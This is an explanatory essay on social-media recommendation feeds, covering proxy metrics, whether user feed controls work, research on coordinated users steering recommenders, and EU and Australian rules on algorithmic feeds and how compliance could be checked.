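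If a month's work on the ranking can raise either average quality by 1 or average pull by 3, tuning for viewing time favours raising pull, which increases viewing time by 3 and lowers gladness by 3. The correlation between viewing time and gladness was accurate for the old mix of videos, in which most of the variation came from quality, but it did not predict the effect of a change that came entirely from pull.

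The Chinese platform could discover its mistake because it logged late-night use and had kept a control group. If it had judged the campaign by how many people saw a reminder, it would have considered the campaign a success. An operator that wants to change something its log doesn't record also needs a survey, as in the three-platform ranking experiment.

### Buttons that work and buttons that seem to

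Users can follow and unfollow accounts, mute people, press "not interested", reset their recommendations where the app allows it, or choose a chronological feed. They can see the resulting feed, but not the one they would have had otherwise.

Suppose a user sees 12 posts a week about a recount and presses "not interested" on several of them. The next week he sees six and concludes that the button works. But the recount is nearly over, and he would have seen eight without the button, so the button accounts for only two of the six missing posts and the end of the recount for the rest. If the recount had instead become front-page news, he might have seen 18 posts with the button and 24 without it. He would then have called the button useless, although it had removed a quarter of the posts.

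An operator could measure the button's effect by disabling it for a random group of users without telling them. Research on such placebo controls suggests that many users wouldn't notice. According to a 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that controls with no function can make users more satisfied, and Loecherbach and colleagues (2021) found that users may not notice even large effects of working controls. A survey asking people whether they feel in control of their feed is therefore poor evidence of whether they are. Both studies are several years old, and operators would have to repeat such tests to learn how well today's buttons work.

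Users can change their recommendations by changing what they watch, as the bots on YouTube did, but they may not know which of their actions affect their feeds. In The Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, Emily Weinstein, who interviews teenagers about technology, says they shape their feeds partly in ways they don't understand. One 17-year-old was tired of posts about proms but got more of them every time she refreshed the app. If Luo's explanation is right, the viewers in the sleep campaign changed their feeds for weeks by watching one short video, presumably without meaning to.

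A chronological feed gives users more predictable control because they can work out why each post appears. But past recommendations may still have influenced whom they follow, and their choice of feed may not last if the app switches back by itself, as Twitter's used to.

### Steering other people's recommendations

Users can also influence each other's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people see. One person's clicks rarely make much difference to a large platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested how much a coordinated group could help a musician by adding a song to members' playlists.

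The researchers used software that the streaming service Deezer has deployed to extend playlists. It learns from existing playlists which songs tend to follow which, then recommends songs to continue a new one. The researchers took a million playlists by American Spotify users, used most of them for training, and added one new song to a small random share of the training playlists. This simulated a group whose members each controlled one playlist and changed nothing else in it.

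The result depended on where they put the song. If every member put it in the same early position, such as the start of the playlist, the software never recommended it in the tests. The best method for small groups was to insert the new song right after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the dataset appear in only one playlist. If a rare song appears in two playlists and the new song follows it in one of them, the new song makes up half of the software's direct evidence about what comes next, whereas a single insertion after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists would barely change that evidence.

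Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also use the term amplification, but they compare a song's recommendations with its presence in the training data rather than with its exposure under another policy. They divide the share of test playlists for which the software recommends the song by the share of training playlists to which the group added it. The table shows the results for three group sizes. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying the group's share by the amplification.

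| Playlists altered | Amplification, song placed after the rarest | Test playlists that get the song | The same, with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 2.1% | 0.86% |

The highest amplification was about 25, which was 40 times that of an average song that appeared equally often in the data. (The paper gives the size of the group that achieved this as 0.025% of playlists, or about 250, in one place and as 60 playlists in another.) Larger groups gained less per member but reached more listeners. Groups with 2% of playlists did better by placing the song just before hits, which achieved an amplification of about 10, so the software recommended the song for roughly a fifth of the test playlists.

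The group needs to know which songs are rare, but the operator doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers tried using the stream counts Spotify displays for each song. Although the counts were from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with complete information. Other listeners lost little, because the recommendations stayed almost as accurate. The songs the new one displaced ranged from obscure to very popular.

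This is good evidence that a few hundred people can steer such a model, but the test was offline. Deezer didn't try to stop anyone, no rival fan clubs competed for the same rare songs, and nobody listened to the recommendations. The effect would appear mostly in other people's apps, so the fans would see little of it. As Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge, a popular artist or one person with many playlists could use the same method.

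Fedorova and colleagues worked out when a similar tactic helps readers with unusual tastes. In their model, mainstream readers pretend to like a niche book. They have to exaggerate enough for the software to detect that taste, but if they exaggerate too much, it classifies them as niche readers and recommends the book to them. In a simulation with data from Goodreads, a book-review site, the tactic improved recommendations for the niche readers. However, the group using it was very large, at 80% of the people who mainly read the 30 most popular books. The extra engagement also raises the operator's score in the model, so users who boost a book in protest at the algorithm may be helping the operator.

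### Duties in the European Union

Regulators can make operators change their feeds. Four articles of the EU's Digital Services Act specifically concern ranking, and were all in force in late 2026. Article 27 covers online platforms generally, except those run by small firms. The other three cover only the very large services that the European Commission has designated.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the ranked items.

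Article 38 requires each recommender to have at least one option that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would qualify, and so would a list of the most popular posts. The terms and conditions must list the option, but few people read them, so The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* exaggerates only a little when it says that nobody in Europe has to mention this right to users.

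Under Article 34, designated services must assess the systemic risks from their design, algorithms and use at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors and people's well-being. Article 35 requires services to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. These measures may include testing and adapting their recommenders.

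### Australia's feed switch

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026. Platforms must offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). They must also assess the risks of addictive design, such as endless scrolling. Users can sue platforms that breach their duty of care, a right the Greens demanded in return for their votes. Fines go up to A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater (The Standard, *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*). The law takes effect in 12 months, so nobody will know how many people use the switch until at least late 2027.

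The Australian government published a draft on 8 September. According to *My feed, My Way*, the official announcement by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells, platforms would have to notify new and existing users that they can choose a default feed, with either personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. The Greens wanted a stronger version that would require a user's explicit consent before a platform showed them algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*.

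These versions could have very different results. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 30 would look for a switch in the settings, 300 would choose the followed-accounts feed if a notification asked them, and 600 would never respond to a request for consent or would refuse it. The same two feeds would then have 30, 300 or 600 people on the unpersonalised one. (The numbers are invented.)

The Australian law is narrower than the European one in at least one respect. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), commenting on the September draft, saw little to suggest that the duty of care would in practice cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the European Act.

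### Checking whether a platform complies

An inspector can check some of these duties without knowing anything about a feed's effects. The table separates what she can check from the effect each duty is presumably meant to have.

| Duty | What an inspector can check | The effect behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the ranking (Article 27) | Whether the published criteria match the code | Users understand their feeds |
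| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Whether viewing history still affects the feed | Users are freer from personalised influence |
| Assess risks (Article 34) | Whether the report covers the listed risks | The operator knows what harm it causes |
| Reduce risks (Article 35) | Whether the operator took the measures | Less harm than without the measures |
| Offer a feed switch (Australia) | Whether the switch is easy to find and works | Users get the feed they want |
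| Assess addictive design (Australia) | Whether the assessment exists | People find it easier to stop |

Article 38 is among the easiest rules to check. An inspector can set up two accounts that follow the same people, watch football on one and political videos on the other, then select the option without profiling on both. If the feeds still differ in line with the viewing histories, the operator has probably broken the rule. Article 38 doesn't require the option to affect users' beliefs, and an operator could comply fully while hardly changing their political views. Users' political views hardly changed when Gauthier's team switched X's algorithm off.

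The operator can also use records from the Australian switch to report how many users chose each feed and how many were still on it a month later, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Wells said that platforms would have to respect the user's choice, and an inspector could test this by checking a few weeks later whether an account's setting had changed back.

Article 34 requires much more. An operator of that size could run a randomised experiment large enough to measure its feed's effect on affective polarisation. It can't measure an effect on public debate in the same way, because the treatment and control groups take part in the same debate. An inspector can therefore check whether the operator has considered the risk, but may be unable to tell whether its estimate is only half the true figure.

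The word "effective" in Article 35 causes a similar problem. Only the comparison with a control group showed that use had risen with the Chinese sleep campaign. Without it, the campaign would have looked like an excellent measure against excessive use, because it had a clear aim, celebrities and proof that viewers received the message. Article 35 doesn't require such a comparison, and neither did the Australian draft, which would have made platforms document their measures and ensure that they remained effective over time.

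Children's use of Instagram and TikTok rose despite Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, according to data from the parental-control app Qustodio reported by The Standard. The rise is a bad sign for the ban, but it doesn't establish that the ban had no effect, because use might have grown faster without it. Families who install a parental-control app may also differ from other families.

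### Design features or proven effects

The argument for regulating a feature before anyone has proved that it causes harm is partly practical. An inspector can see in a minute whether a feed scrolls endlessly, but an effect on beliefs may take years to appear and then be impossible to separate from other influences. Weinstein points out that personalisation adds to the difficulty, because everyone's experience differs by design. Requiring proof would also give operators, who hold most of the data, a reason not to look for it.

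The government's review of its older online safety law, summarised in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), concluded that removing harmful items one by one can't keep up with the scale of the problem, and that operators have a commercial incentive to keep addictive features. A duty that covers design works against that incentive before anyone is harmed. Some duties can also be justified without evidence of harm. For example, a government may think that people who want to see their friends' posts in chronological order should have that option, even if it doesn't improve their political views.

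The main argument against requiring specific design changes by law is that, for many features, nobody knows whether they help or harm users. Hiding toxic posts made people more anxious and depressed in one experiment, and Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy news than the ranked one. A law requiring either change to protect users might have harmed some of them.

Design rules are also proxies, so they can fail as viewing time does. If a law bans endless scrolling because it keeps people up at night, an operator can comply fully by substituting a large "next" button that has most of the same effect. A rule may also cover too little of what people see. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) argued that the Australian switch gives users control over only one component of a much larger digital ecosystem.

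The Office of Impact Analysis summary warns that the law may lead services to moderate more strictly than the government intends. The conservative opposition objected that the law gives the government too much power over speech, although the government had removed a clause that would have let ministers define harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. The official estimate of the cost to business is only A$1.4 million a year, but it describes the costs of legal work, compliance systems and reporting. Lost advertising revenue could be much larger. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that engagement falls when feeds become chronological, but suggests that less scrolling might be good for people.

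Regulating design is easiest to justify when users are owed the feature itself, such as a working switch or an honest explanation. It is harder to justify when a government bans a feature to reduce a harm it hasn't measured. In that case, regulators could require operators to introduce the change for a random group of users first, then survey users with and without it before everyone gets it. Australia has a year to try this with the feed switch. The test would have caught the sleep campaign within a week, but it would miss effects that spread between users.
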